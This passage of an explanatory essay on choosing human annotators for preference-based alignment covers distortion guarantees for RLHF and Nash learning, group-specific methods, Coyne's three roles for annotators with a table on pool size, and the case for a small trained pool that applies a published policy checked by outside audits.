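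Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. Instead of training a reward model, it looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat in a vote. For large β, RLHF's worst case is at least twice as bad, and it can grow exponentially with β when the chatbot has to stay close to its starting version. The limit still applies to both methods when each person provides two or more comparisons.

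These are worst cases, and a method with a better guarantee won't necessarily do better on a particular question. For example, Nash learning would also choose the medium summary, because that summary narrowly wins both votes.

A chatbot that knows something about its users can avoid some of the loss by giving different groups different answers. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed a method that learns from one comparison per person and extends the guarantee to every group the company names in advance, even if the groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

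The size of the pool matters here because the statistical error for a group depends on how many of its members took part. If a group makes up 5% of the pool, the pool must be 20 times as large to get the same accuracy for that group as for the whole population. Group membership must also help predict preferences. When members share a favourite response, distortion for that group can approach 1, but if membership is unrelated to preferences, the worst case is no better than before. Grouping people by age or gender may therefore achieve little, while asking users whether they like short answers could help a lot.

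### Three accounts of what annotators are for

None of these calculations settles whose preferences should count. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. They can provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, which means that the company has a reason to follow their decisions because of whom they represent, even if it disagrees.

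Coyne says more about selecting annotators than about how many to hire, but each role also has implications for the size of the pool:

| Role of annotators | Whom to select | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who decide cases as the designers would | As few as can do the work reliably |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Enough independent judgements to correct individual mistakes |
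| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample of that community | Enough to estimate the views of the smallest group of interest |
| Authority | A random, representative group whose decisions the company agrees to accept | Enough for the group to speak credibly for the public |

Problems arise when a project mixes these roles. A company that wants evidence about public opinion shouldn't reject applicants for disagreeing with its staff. Coyne also warns companies against presenting their own choices as the judgement of independent annotators, because this hides who is responsible for the result.

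Coyne treats Anthropic's HH project as an example of the evidence account. The researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" themselves, hoping to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. They selected people by the quality of their writing, not by agreement, and later found that crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. Giving crowdworkers this freedom suits the aim, but a small number of people did most of the work, which undermines it. A crowd with an effective size of 31 can still correct independent mistakes about facts, but it gives only a rough estimate of a wider community's tastes.

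A proportional sample may not be the best choice for evidence about harm either. People exposed to a particular harm may notice it when others don't, so Coyne argues for including a wide range of perspectives. A company might recruit 30 people from a group that would supply only five in a proportional sample of 500. It could reweight the labels if it also wanted an estimate of general opinion.

### A small pool applying a public policy

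The strongest case for a small pool is that it can apply a written policy that everyone can read. Training a reward model on thousands of people's tastes produces compromises that nobody explicitly chose, and outsiders can't easily see whose preferences were overridden. With a published policy, critics can point to a rule and ask the company to change it. The company also remains clearly responsible for the outcome, which Coyne considers a reason for having annotators extend the designers' judgement. He adds that companies have a legitimate interest in how their products speak, particularly on matters of style.

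In this arrangement, the labels show how the policy applies to each case, as the trained annotators' labels do in the study by Mishra and colleagues. If two trained annotators disagree, one of them may have misread the guidelines, or the guidelines may be unclear. The company can discuss the case, revise the wording and relabel the affected items. This is much easier with 20 annotators than with 2,000, and if the 20 apply the policy correctly, hiring more would add nothing.

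Coyne's main objection is that this gives a few designers too much power. But the public can help write the policy without labelling the data. He describes Collective Constitutional AI, in which a representative outside group chooses the principles and a language model applies them. Trained annotators could apply such principles too. For instance, a company could ask 1,000 randomly selected people to decide when a chatbot should refuse to discuss a dangerous subject, then train 20 annotators to apply their decision. The labels would then be consistent and follow a rule that reflects a broad range of views.

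This works less well when the policy leaves important choices open. As with the three psychiatrists, the annotators fill the gaps with their own views, which have more influence when the pool is small. The company also can't learn from a policy how many people like long answers, so if it wants to satisfy its users on matters of taste, it has to ask a broad sample of them.

An occasional check by outsiders can show whether a problem lies in the policy or in how the small pool applies it. The company could show a few hundred members of the public the policy and a random sample of the pool's decisions, then ask separately whether each decision follows the policy and whether they agree with the result. If most people say that a decision breaks the policy, the annotators need more training or the policy needs clearer wording. If most say that it follows the policy but disagree with the result,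 retraining the annotators won't help, and the company should reconsider the policy.
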